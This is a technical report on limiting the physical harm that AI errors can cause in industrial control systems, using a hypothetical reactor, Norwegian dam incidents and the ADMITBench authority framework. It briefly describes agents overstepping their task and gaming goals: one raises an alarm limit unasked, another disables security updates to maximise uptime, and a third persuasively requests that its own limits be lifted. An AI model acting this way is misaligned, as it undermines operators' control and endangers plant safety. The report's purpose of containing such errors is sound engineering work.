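# Designing operational technology so that AI errors have bounded consequences

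## Industrial control systems and where AI connects to them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the valves of a refinery, the breakers of a power grid or the pumps of a waterworks. An AI error in information technology (IT), which handles data, usually produces a bad document or record that someone can correct, but in OT the same kind of error can cause dangerous heat, pressure or motion. Plant designers have long assumed that sensors drift, valves stick and operators misjudge, and they have built safeguards to contain those failures. AI is a newer source of error for these safeguards to contain, and it can connect to a plant at several different points.

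### From sensor to valve

Most automatic control runs in loops. For example, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat may be cooled by coolant flowing through a jacket around it. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, or target temperature, and calculates how far to open the coolant valve. An actuator moves the valve, which changes the coolant flow and therefore the temperature, and the sensor measures the new value. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

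The calculation inside the controller is usually short. Write e for the measured temperature minus the setpoint. A common rule for the valve is then

valve opening = K_p · e + K_i · ∫e dt + K_d · de/dt

where K_p scales the reaction to the present error, K_i the reaction to error that has built up over time, and K_d the reaction to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants, and anyone who knows them can work out what the controller will do with any history of temperatures. A neural network with millions of learned weights allows no such reading, which is one reason why engineers hesitate to put one in the controller's place.

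Control loops can also be nested. The temperature controller often sets a target for coolant flow, and a second, faster controller adjusts the valve to meet it. A supervisory program can in turn supply the temperature setpoint. An AI system can therefore steer the process by supplying only that setpoint, with no direct connection to the valve.

### Controllers, operators and the safety system

The controller in such a loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a program an engineer has written. The controllers that keep a process at its setpoints during normal operation together make up the basic process control system.

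Supervisory systems sit above the local controllers. On a single site, a distributed control system (DCS) sends setpoints to the controllers and collects their readings. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does similar work from a control centre for equipment spread over a region, such as a pipeline or a power grid. In NIST's example, the centre polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds and can send them new setpoints as required. A setpoint is therefore already a number that one computer writes into another. The controller acts on a setpoint from a learned model just as it would on one typed by an operator, unless someone has built in a check.

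Operators watch the process on screens called human-machine interfaces, where they can also change setpoints, answer alarms and take manual control. NIST notes that most safety-critical operations need human oversight, but that some control tasks run too fast or too regularly for people to perform them reliably. These two facts cause much of the difficulty of placing a human between an AI system and a plant.

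The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state. When a measurement crosses a fixed limit, the SIS shuts the process down automatically, which is called a trip. Designers often keep the SIS independent of the basic process control system so that it still works if that system fails, though NIST notes that some newer products combine the two and let them communicate.

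### The Purdue model and the AI at each level

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme developed at Purdue University in the early 1990s that divides an industrial organisation's systems into Levels 0 to 5. *The Purdue Model*, Mathezer's introduction for the security-training body SANS, assigns Levels 0 to 3 to OT and Levels 4 and 5 to IT. Devices at lower levels have more direct access to the physical process and fewer built-in security features, so they depend more on the defences above them.

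In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), sorted AI applications by the same levels. The table condenses the one in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
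| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Data for training predictive models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained predictive models in the controller, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
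| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production-management systems, archives of process data | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; combined analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

The table mostly places predictive models in the plant and language models in the office, where they may use data exported from the plant. The agencies include both established and potential uses, so the table shows where AI fits rather than what plants actually run. Apart from the small models at Level 1, almost every entry has AI monitoring or advising, and none has it choosing the setpoints of a process. CISA and its partners do expect such systems, though, since elsewhere in the guidance they advise caution with AI that directly influences control.

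Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes DCS and SCADA products that now embed AI to help with process control. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing industrial agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with plant personnel keeping control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Initiating actions goes further than most of the uses in the agencies' table. By contrast, TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* reports that most industrial agents coordinate work, for example by routing a job to a technician, and cites a 2026 qualitative study in which companies still struggled to verify what agents produce. All of these sources are trade press, and an announcement is weak evidence of what any site has switched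 on, though it is better evidence of where products are heading.

The Purdue model has critics because cloud services and remote connections cut across its levels. Mathezer recounts a 2019 conference debate in which one speaker pronounced it dead, but Mathezer thinks sorting equipment by function remains useful even where the network no longer follows the hierarchy. That seems right for AI, though an assessor also has to record two levels for each system, the level where the model runs and the level where its output takes effect. For example, a language model on a Level 4 server has no connection to a PLC, but its errors still reach Level 1 if an engineer copies its suggested program into that PLC.

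### Four kinds of AI

The agencies' definition of AI is broad enough to include ladder logic (the traditional notation for programming PLCs) and even some safety instrumented systems. Their advice concentrates on systems that learn from data, as does this report.

A predictive model turns measurements into a forecast or a label, such as "this bearing will fail within a month". CISA and its partners describe a fictional case in which a model warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. They identify the risk that the owner replaces equipment too early, which costs money but hurts nobody. The harm stays small because the output goes to a maintenance planner. If a designer wired a similar forecast to a breaker, a model with the same error rate could disconnect working equipment.

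A reinforcement-learning controller chooses actions using a rule it learns in training, often in a simulator. During training, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually learns which actions have the highest expected reward for given measurements. The rule does not account for anything the reward omits, so if the designers reward output and low energy use but forget pump wear, the controller may well run the pump until it fails. The agencies list reinforcement learning as a machine-learning technique but do not assign such controllers to any Purdue level.

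Language-model advisers use ordinary prose to answer questions such as what an alarm means, which procedure applies, or what to check next. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can get different answers. Their answers can also be plausible but false, and for this reason CISA and its partners say they almost certainly should not be used for safety decisions.

An AI agent plans and acts through software tools with little step-by-step direction. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) describes an agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners wrote that guidance for IT environments. An agent in a plant would have the same components, but its tools might include the software that programs a controller.

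### An example reactor

This example uses a hypothetical reactor, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The reactor is a cooled vessel of the kind already described, and it normally runs at 150 °C. An alarm sounds in the control room at 165 °C, and the reactor trips at 180 °C. When cooling falls short, the contents can heat up by up to 3 °C a minute. The last safeguard is a relief valve, which opens under excess pressure and uses no software.

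An AI system sets three quantities:

- the temperature setpoint;
- the feed rate, meaning how fast raw material enters and so how much heat the reaction can release;
- a ceiling on coolant flow, which saves pumping energy by preventing the ordinary controller from drawing more coolant than the AI has calculated to be necessary.

The ordinary temperature controller still moves the coolant valve, but only up to that ceiling. This third output is the one that can leave the controller unable to do its job, although it looks the most harmless of the three because it is meant to save energy. If the temperature rises when the valve is already at the ceiling, the controller cannot open it any further.

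Such a system would sit at Level 2 or 3 of the Purdue model. The three numbers could come from a reinforcement-learning controller, an agent, or a predictive model paired with an optimiser. The same numbers would have the same effect on the reactor whichever of these supplied them.

### What a wrong output looks like

"The AI makes an error" covers several different events, and each reaches the reactor by its own path.

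- A wrong value. The AI writes a setpoint of 170 °C where 150 °C was right. The temperature controller then works exactly as designed and takes the reactor past its alarm.
- A late value. The AI raises the coolant ceiling to the correct level, but five minutes after the reactor needed it. At 3 °C a minute the contents have gained 15 °C by then, the whole distance from normal running to the alarm.
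- False advice. The alarm sounds at 165 °C, and a language-model adviser tells the operator that the sensor has a known fault. The operator silences the alarm and waits.
- A missed alarm. A predictive model that monitors the coolant pump classes a failing bearing as healthy. Nobody inspects the pump, because the staff have come to rely on the model to tell them when to look.
- An unrequested action. An engineer asks an agent to cut the number of nuisance alarms, and the agent moves the alarm limit from 165 °C to 175 °C.

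These cases are hypothetical, but the agencies describe the mechanisms behind them. CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the strict timing needs of OT, that a cloud connection can add delay, and that operators who over-rely on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and lead to further human error. ASD's ACSC gives an IT example similar to the unrequested action, in which an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose, a pattern known as specification gaming.

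NIST's list of possible OT security incidents closely resembles the list of possible AI errors. It includes delayed information, unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, inaccurate information sent to operators, and interference with safety systems. NIST had attackers and accidents in mind, but a valve moves the same way whatever the source of the command, so many safeguards against those incidents also work against AI errors. However, an attacker can pick the worst moment and strike several safeguards at once. An AI error with no attacker behind it isn't targeted in this way, although one bad model feeding several systems could have a similar effect by accident.

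### Rarer errors and smaller consequences

To reduce the harm from these errors, engineers can make them rarer through better training data, more testing, and checks for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions the model learned. Much of the agencies' guidance concerns this work. Engineers can also limit the damage an error can do once it has happened, which is the aim of designing for bounded consequences.

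The first aim is not enough, as the reactor example shows. Suppose the AI writes a new setpoint every minute, or 525,600 a year, and one in 100,000 is badly wrong. The reactor then receives about five bad setpoints a year. A model with a tenth of the error rate would still send one roughly every two years, and the engineer could not tell from the lower rate whether that one would spoil a batch or burst the vessel.

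The error rate is also hard to measure in emergencies, when errors matter most. CISA and its partners note that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data, and a model trained on few examples of a plant in trouble may perform worst in those conditions. An error rate of one in 100,000 measured during normal operation is weak evidence of the rate in the hour after a coolant pump fails.

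Making errors rarer still helps, because each error that takes the reactor to 180 °C requires the trip to work, and trips sometimes fail. But a fixed upper limit of, say, 155 °C on the setpoint blocks a command for 170 °C at either error rate, provided that the limit works and the AI cannot change it.

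## Tracing what a wrong AI output can physically do

A 155 °C limit on the reactor's setpoint does little good if some other AI output can overheat the reactor by a different route. Before choosing any limits, engineers therefore need to trace each output through the plant. The tracing takes five steps:

1. List every output of the AI system, including alarms, scores, files and messages to people as well as commands.
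2. Follow each output to the device, program or person that acts on it, and continue until some piece of equipment moves, or fails to move when it should.
3. Assume the worst value that the receiving interface accepts.
4. Record the physical result and how long it takes to develop.
5. Record what would stop it.

In the third step, the assessor assumes that the AI will one day write the worst value a field accepts, however well the model did in testing. If a setpoint field accepts any number from 0 to 300, the assessor checks what would happen at both 0 and 300, since the largest value isn't always the worst. The assessor also checks what would happen if the value stopped updating, because a number that was right an hour ago may be dangerous now.

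In the fifth step, a safeguard counts only if the same AI cannot weaken it, so the alarm at 165 °C does not count if the AI can change the alarm limit.

### The reactor's three outputs

Suppose the reactor's interface accepts setpoints from 0 to 300 °C, feed rates up to the feed pump's full capacity, and coolant ceilings from fully closed to fully open. Suppose also that the contents can heat up by at most 3 °C a minute with the feed pump at full capacity, no coolant flowing and the usual amount of unreacted material in the vessel. Starting from 150 °C, the contents then need at least 5 minutes to reach the alarm temperature and at least 10 minutes to reach the trip temperature.

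| AI output | Worst high-temperature value | Physical result | Shortest time to the trip | What would stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature setpoint | 300 °C | The controller closes the coolant valve and the contents heat up | 10 minutes | Operator's response to the alarm; trip; relief valve |
| Feed rate | Full pump capacity | The reaction may release more heat than the coolant removes | 10 minutes | Temperature controller, if the ceiling leaves it enough coolant; then alarm, trip and relief valve |
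| Coolant ceiling | Fully closed | The controller calls for coolant but cannot open the valve | 10 minutes | Operator's response to the alarm; trip; relief valve |

The operator has 5 minutes between the alarm and the trip, and must spend part of that time working out which number is wrong.

The feed-rate row lists the temperature controller as a safeguard, but one AI system sets both the feed rate and the coolant ceiling. If a faulty sensor reads the reactor temperature 20 °C too low, the AI system may raise the feed rate and lower the coolant ceiling at once, since both changes would suit a cold reactor. The assessor should therefore remove the controller from that row and trace the three outputs together as well as one at a time.

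The low end of the setpoint range needs its own calculation, because a command to cool the reactor could be the most dangerous one. At a setpoint of 0 °C, the controller opens the coolant valve as far as it can, the reaction slows, and raw material that would normally react on arrival collects in the vessel. If the temperature later recovers, this material can react all at once and heat the contents faster than 3 °C a minute.

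### Limits that the equipment sets

The times in the table do not depend on how good the AI is. They come from the size of the feed pump, the reaction and the mass of the contents, none of which the AI can change by writing a number. Many plants have limits of this kind. The flow through a fully open valve, for example, is roughly

Q = C · A · √(2gh)

where A is the area of the opening, h the height of water above it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and C a factor for losses. A command can open the valve fully but cannot widen it, and even four times the height of water only doubles the flow.

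Stored energy sets a similar limit. If feed and cooling both stop, the contents of a reactor can warm by at most

ΔT = E / (m · c)

where E is the heat that the unreacted material can still release, m the mass of the contents and c the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. Take a vessel at 150 °C that holds 1,000 kg, with c at 2 kJ per kilogram per degree. If the unreacted material can release 40,000 kJ, the temperature rises by 20 °C at most and never reaches a trip at 180 °C. With 100,000 kJ it could reach 200 °C. A plant that keeps less unreacted material in the vessel is safer against every cause of lost cooling, AI errors included.

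A cyberattack in Norway gives a measured case of such a limit. Attacks with physical effects are uncommon. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. In April 2025, intruders got into the control system of a dam at Lake Risevatnet, in the municipality of Bremanger. According to heise online's *Cyberattack*, they used a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach over the web, and fully opened the outlet that supplies the river's minimum flow. Norwegian authorities later said Russian hackers were likely responsible, Fortune (2026) reports. No AI was involved, but the equipment would have responded in the same way to the same command from a mistaken model.

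WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), a notice for water utilities that draws on Norwegian press reports, describes an attack that made a dam's outlet release 497 litres a second more than the required minimum. Four hours passed before anyone noticed, and the extra water came to about 7,200 cubic metres. Officials estimated that the riverbed could carry up to 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow took up only 2.5% of its capacity. The attack put nobody in danger, although no safeguard had stopped it in that time. The size of the outlet limited the flow without anyone having to detect the attack.

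The margin also depended on the weather. If the river had already been carrying 19,600 litres a second, the same command would have taken it past its capacity. An assessor who records such a valve as "harmless" should also record the river conditions.

Closing the valve might well have done more damage than opening it. NVE, Norway's water regulator, imposed a 400,000-kroner penalty on a fish-farming company in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr* (2019) after the same river ran dry for 2 hours and 23 minutes in September 2017. Salmon, trout and eels died. The regulator blamed construction work that had blocked the outflow, not a valve. But the company's licence required it to release 370 to 540 litres a second for the fish, depending on the season, and a command to shut the valve could cut off that water unless the lake was high enough to spill over the dam.

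### Starting from the harm

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has built a method around physical limits of this kind, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), to protect critical plants from sabotage. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) begins by assuming that an attacker already has every password, physical access to the site, and a good knowledge of the process. Assessors can then concentrate on what the attacker could make the equipment do, without having to estimate how likely a break-in is. They can likewise assume that an AI's wrong output has already been written, since the rate of AI errors is so hard to measure in an emergency.

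In the first of CCE's four phases, a team of engineers and security staff sets a threshold for how much harm matters. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a power outage that costs more than a million dollars to repair. The team lists events that would cross the threshold, drawing on human error, engineering failures and natural disasters as well as attacks, and then deletes any that nobody could cause by cyber means. For the reactor, the threshold might be any event that opens the relief valve, and the team would delete events that no AI output could cause or make worse.

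The team scores the remaining events 0, 1, 3 or 5 on criteria such as duration, safety and cost. One criterion is how widely the affected technology is used. If a utility uses the same remote terminal unit at every substation, maintenance is simpler, but one attack could disable every unit. A company that runs one AI model on twenty reactors has the same exposure, so it should score a bad model update as an event at all twenty.

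The second phase maps the systems that each event depends on, and the third works out what an attacker would need to know. The fourth tries to eliminate the physical effect by changing the equipment or the process. The team turns to detection and other defences only where that is impossible. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) therefore promises "engineering solutions—not just cyber controls".

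For the reactor, engineers could fit a smaller feed pump, or add a bypass pipe that carries some coolant around the valve whatever the valve's position. Software cannot undo either change, but the smaller pump caps production, and the bypass uses some of the pumping energy that the AI's coolant ceiling is meant to save. A range limit in software sacrifices less, but it holds only while nobody can rewrite it.

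Such changes are usually cheapest before anyone buys the pump, which is the argument for cyber-informed engineering (CIE), the broader approach behind CCE. Industrial Cyber's *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems* explains that under CIE, engineers consider cybersecurity throughout design, development and maintenance.

Some practitioners doubt that every plant needs the full method. Dale Peterson (2021), who writes on industrial security, thinks CCE is most useful to organisations that are new to the subject or want its documented rigour. For organisations with mature programmes that have concentrated on security controls, he recommends a cyber process hazard analysis, which adds attacks to a plant's ordinary study of what can go wrong. He also offers a two-sentence version of CCE that begins by identifying the high-consequence events a cyberattack could cause.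 A version that short is probably enough to start with at a site with one reactor and three AI outputs.

### Paths through people and other programs

An AI adviser with no connection to the plant may still cause more harm than an AI controller. The reactor's AI system can change three numbers, whereas an operator who trusts an adviser can change any setting available on their screen. The worst value to assume for advice is therefore the most harmful instruction that its reader has the authority to carry out. Many readers would refuse an absurd instruction, but how many is a matter of judgement, so a cautious assessor first assumes that the reader will follow it.

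Indirect paths also have two times to record: how long the error can go unnoticed, and how quickly the harm develops once it starts. If an adviser wrongly attributes the 165 °C alarm to a faulty sensor, the reactor can reach the trip point 5 minutes after the alarm sounds. If a predictive model classifies a failing coolant pump as healthy and the maintenance planner postpones the inspection, the error may have no visible effect for weeks. When the pump fails, the reactor can still go from 150 °C to the trip point in 10 minutes.

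False readings can pass from one program to another. Freeman and colleagues warn that an attacker could send false data to automatic equipment, or give operators a false picture that leads them to act. An AI system could do the same by mistake. Suppose a model estimates the concentration of raw material in the reactor, which no sensor measures, and a second program uses the estimate to set the feed rate. The second program cannot distinguish an estimate from a measurement, so the model in effect controls the feed pump, even if its designers meant the estimate only for display.

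The worst error an AI alarm filter can make is to hide an alarm that operators need to see. The failure of the Braskereidfoss dam in Norway in August 2023 shows what can happen when operators miss alarms, although no AI was involved. Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023), which includes an inquiry by the consultancy DNV, describes the failure. Operators controlled the unstaffed power station remotely from Lillehammer. During a severe storm, they were dealing with a very large number of alarms from other sites and did not notice several alarms warning that the water at Braskereidfoss was rising. Nobody opened the floodgates, and water flowed over the dam, flooded the power station, and finally broke through the embankment.

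DNV found no technical fault. Opening the floodgates was the only safeguard against overtopping, and it depended entirely on an operator, who had to act before the flood disabled the gate motors and the emergency generator. The assessor should therefore check that each safeguard in step 5 would still work by the time someone thought of using it. DNV recommended an automatic regulator that opens the gates when the operators do not.

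At Bremanger, the size of the outlet limited what a wrong command could do. Equipment limits gave no protection at Braskereidfoss, where the error was a failure to act. The harm from such an error depends on what the missing action was meant to control, in this case a river in flood.

### Outputs and users missing from the list

Few organisations appear to have done this tracing. In a survey by Takepoint Research, an industrial-security analyst firm, 11.9% of respondents had made and reviewed a formal map of the AI decisions that could directly affect physical equipment, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running. Two security vendors, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber, and Nozomi announced the result in July (Nozomi Networks, 2026).

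The announcement does not state how many people responded. According to Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), the questionnaire was anonymous and took four to five minutes. Most of it concerned AI for defending OT networks, such as tools that detect intruders, rather than AI that helps run a process. Only 7.9% of respondents had deployed AI for several OT security functions, so many of those without a map may have had little AI to map. The survey suggests that formal mapping is rare among respondents, but it cannot establish that nine in ten plants run AI whose effects nobody has traced.

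The question also covered only decisions that could "directly influence" physical processes. An organisation could truthfully answer yes without tracing any advice, alarms or postponed inspections. Yet an editorial brief for an article on the survey, in Industrial Cyber's *SME Questionnaire Form*, describes the immediate concern as AI alerts, risk scores and recommendations that influence engineers and operators, rather than autonomous control.

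Even a thorough map goes out of date. Suppose a software update a year after the review gives the reactor's AI a fourth output, a forecast of the temperature ten minutes ahead. The forecast appears on a screen, and the plant's data archive stores it. An engineer then sets the production-scheduling program to read the forecast from the archive and start the next feed when the predicted temperature is low enough. Neither change touches the three outputs in the table, but a forecast that is too low can now start the feed pump. The team that maintains the AI may never learn of the new connection, because at many sites reading from an archive requires no permission.

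Sometimes a model is missing from the list entirely. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, describes plant staff building and deploying a model to reduce downtime without the company's security department knowing that it exists or what it may recommend. This single account doesn't show how common such models are, but it suggests that an assessor should ask plant staff as well as the IT department.

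Tracing backward catches some of these omissions. The assessor starts at each valve, pump and breaker and works back through every number that can affect it. From the feed pump, this would lead to the scheduling program and then to the forecast. A plant's list of valves and pumps usually changes more slowly than its list of AI outputs, so it is a steadier starting point. Tracing backward still misses cases where an operator reads a forecast on a screen and acts on it.

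Neither direction works well for an agent that can write control logic, because nobody can list in advance every program it might produce. The assessor instead has to enter everything the agent's programming tool can change.

The people doing the tracing can also leave out conditions that matter. Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's risk analyses for its dam did not cover a storm that would demand the operators' attention at many sites at once. The dam failed on the night of such a storm, even though the gates worked, the alarms sounded and the control room was staffed.

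## Choosing how much authority the AI gets

Once engineers know what each AI output can do to the plant, they can decide how freely the AI may use it. The reactor's AI system could display a new coolant ceiling for an operator to type in, prepare a change that takes effect when the operator approves it, or write the new ceiling straight to the controller. A wrong ceiling can do the same damage in all three cases, but the steps between the AI's output and the valve differ.

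### Three levels of authority

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements into three levels: advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous. It is a framework for testing the advice that language models give about industrial plants. Its developers, at the company Refiant and Imperial College London, published it in August as a draft white paper. They define the levels by what a model may propose. The supervised level corresponds to human confirmation, and constrained autonomy to closed-loop AI control within fixed limits. The table applies the levels to the reactor.

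| Level | What the AI can do | What an error must pass through | What the plant gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Explain, recommend a value, suggest calling someone; it cannot write to the controller | The operator, who must accept the advice and enter it; then alarm, trip and relief valve | Speed, operators' time, and any saving that needs frequent small adjustments |
| Supervised | Prepare a change within set bounds, which waits for approval | The bounds and the approver; then alarm, trip and relief valve | Speed, though less of the operators' time |
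| Constrained autonomous | Write values within a fixed operating range without approval | The limits of that range; then alarm, trip and relief valve | Savings available only outside the range, and operators' practice in running the plant by hand |

Even at the advisory level, which looks the safest, bad advice can lead an operator to change any setting available on their screen. The limits that engineers place on the AI's own commands at the two higher levels do not prevent this unless they also apply to settings that people enter.

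Requiring a person's approval can also delay a correct command. If the reactor suddenly needs a higher coolant ceiling and the operator takes four minutes to approve it, the contents can reach 162 °C, just short of the alarm. An AI with permission to raise the ceiling itself would avoid almost all of that delay.

The reactor's AI system therefore doesn't need a single level of authority for everything it does. Engineers could let it raise the coolant ceiling on its own but require approval to lower it, because a ceiling that is too low can leave the reactor short of cooling, while one that is too high only wastes pumping energy.

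### Changing the level during a fault

Misra and colleagues allow the AI's authority to narrow during an incident if the evidence has become unreliable, the plant is running abnormally, or site policy requires it. Model output stating that a broader action is necessary is not a valid reason to widen that authority. A recommendation that exceeds the model's role fails the test even if it would have helped.

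A control system should not lift a limit because the AI asks it to, since the request comes from the component whose errors the limit exists to contain. For example, if a temperature sensor reads 20 °C too low, the AI controlling a reactor might ask to exceed its maximum feed rate. The request would be reasonable given that reading, and a language model could argue for it persuasively. Granting it would remove the limit when the AI was wrong and the limit was needed.

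Sometimes the AI will be right and the limit will block a useful action. The AI can then alert an operator, who can take the action by hand. Engineers can also widen the range after the incident, once they have evidence that doesn't come from the model.

Narrowing the AI's authority also takes preparation. If a fault switches the reactor's AI to advisory mode while the coolant ceiling is low, the ceiling stays low until someone changes it. Engineers therefore have to choose in advance what value each output takes when the AI loses its authority, such as a fully open ceiling, a setpoint of 150 °C and a modest feed rate. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, for example when AI outputs fall below performance or safety limits. A simpler controller often has to take over at that point, because a person would have only 5 minutes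 between the reactor's alarm and its trip.

### Correct diagnosis, inadmissible action

A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend an action that operators should not take. In an example from Misra and colleagues, a model correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor, but its advice may break a procedure, rely on a suspect flow measurement, exceed the model's authority or come too late. They call an action admissible if the evidence supports it, the rules permit it and its physical consequences are acceptable.

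Conversely, a model can give sound advice even when its diagnosis is incomplete. If it cannot distinguish a failing coolant pump from a faulty thermometer, it may advise the operator to check a second thermometer and call the shift supervisor. ADMITBench accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions, so a model does not lose marks for holding back when it lacks evidence or authority.

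The framework turns each recommendation into a structured record and puts it through five pass-or-fail gates:

- T0: Is the record complete, and does it match the description of the plant?
- T1: Is the evidence available, current and consistent with the state of the plant?
- T2: Does the record address the hazard that matters, or hand the decision to someone who can?
- T3: Do the model's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action, and is there a way to recover from it?
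- T4: Do the predicted physical consequences stay acceptable over a set period?

Only a record that passes all five gets an overall score,

A = 0.15 s₁ + 0.15 s₂ + 0.20 s₃ + 0.30 s₄ + 0.20 s₅

where s₁ to s₄ measure, from 0 to 1, how well the record did at gates T1 to T4, and s₅ measures how useful the action is compared with other permitted ones. Without the gates, an action that the model had no authority to take could score 0 on s₃, full marks on everything else and 0.80 overall. It might then outrank a permitted but less useful action. With the gates, it gets no score at all.

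The plant's description fixes the period for T4, and the model cannot shorten it. This matters for errors with delayed effects. A command to cool the example reactor to 0 °C would look harmless for the first few minutes, while unreacted material built up in the vessel.

The gates use fixed rules rather than a second language model, so the same record always gets the same verdict. But people write those rules, and a wrong limit in the plant's description will produce wrong verdicts every time.

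ADMITBench includes profiles of two plants, a jacket-cooled stirred reactor much like the one in this report and a distillation column. The distillation profile includes a case in which the model lacks the authority to act and should escalate. One project wrote both profiles, so they give no independent evidence that the framework would suit a very different plant. The benchmark also has no held-out cases, so a developer could tune a model to the published ones. An assessor can use the white paper's questions now, but the paper reports no results for any model, so it doesn't show how often language models get them wrong. It also doesn't establish how operators in a real control room would react to a model's advice.

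### Closed-loop AI in working plants

Google moved the cooling of several data centres from advisory AI to closed-loop control. Its first system, in use from 2016, recommended changes to fans and other cooling equipment, and data-centre managers decided whether to make them. This cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

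In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain why Google moved beyond a system that only made recommendations. The operators had learned some better practices from it, but carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

In the newer design, an AI system in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, checks the rest against the operators' safety constraints, and sends the best to the data centre. The local control system there checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. This second check can catch errors in the cloud software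 or in transmission, but it adds much less protection if both lists of constraints omit the same hazard.

The other safeguards include continuous monitoring and an automatic return to a neutral state if the AI violates a constraint. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

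Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. This figure and the earlier 40% may not share a baseline, so comparing them does not establish which arrangement saves more energy. Nor is there evidence in these figures that removing the operator's decision increased the savings, and the clearer gain was in operators' time.

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa used a reinforcement-learning controller to set valve positions directly at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi. The plant's distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Ordinary controllers could not handle sudden weather changes, so operators had been adjusting two valves by hand.

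Yokogawa (2022) describes the gradual introduction of an AI controller. The controller first learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. The team then checked its behaviour against live data and against past operating records, including what it would have done during past problems. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Finally, the AI ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment, and staff had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

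The trial later resumed and ran for almost a year in total, after which the plant's owner formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems, although the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year. The column used 40% less steam to keep the liquid at the right level than it did under manual control. That figure does not cover the whole plant's consumption.

Yokogawa has since installed several reinforcement-learning controllers at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, where they control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) calls them "autonomous control AI agents", but they are not language-model agents. The companies again trained the AI on a simulator, then introduced it in three phases and connected it to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions. Initial results show 10% to 15%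 less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acidic gases) and about 5% less electricity. The announcement does not give the length of the trial, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

All of these results come from companies that built, sold or used the systems. They are decent evidence that closed-loop AI can run a process well in ordinary conditions. They are much weaker evidence about rare errors, partly because none of the accounts counts how often a safeguard had to step in. Even a perfect record over a year leaves a lot of room. If dangerous errors occur at random, at an average of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

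P = e^(−λT)

With λ = 3 and T = 1, P is about 5%, so an error-free year is good evidence only against rates above about three errors a year. A 35-day trial rules out only rates above about 31 a year. An AI that sent the example reactor a badly wrong setpoint once every two years would complete a one-year trial without an error about six times in ten.

### Language models in buildings and on grids

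None of those three systems used a language model to choose its actions. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked for such uses in 66 peer-reviewed studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They sorted the studies by who holds responsibility. In some, a person makes the decision after reading the model's advice, or reviews code or other text the model has written. In others, the model issues low-risk commands itself, such as changes to comfort settings. The highest level covers models that issue commands with direct safety implications, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight.

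No study reached that highest level. Four let the model act alone in low-risk roles. The reviewers judged that no study was ready for industry to adopt now and that only three were close to ready. They found no sustained operational use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 had run only in simulation. The main exception was a trial in which a language model adjusted the heating and cooling in a real office over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. Energy use fell by 47.9% when the model worked without additional methods.

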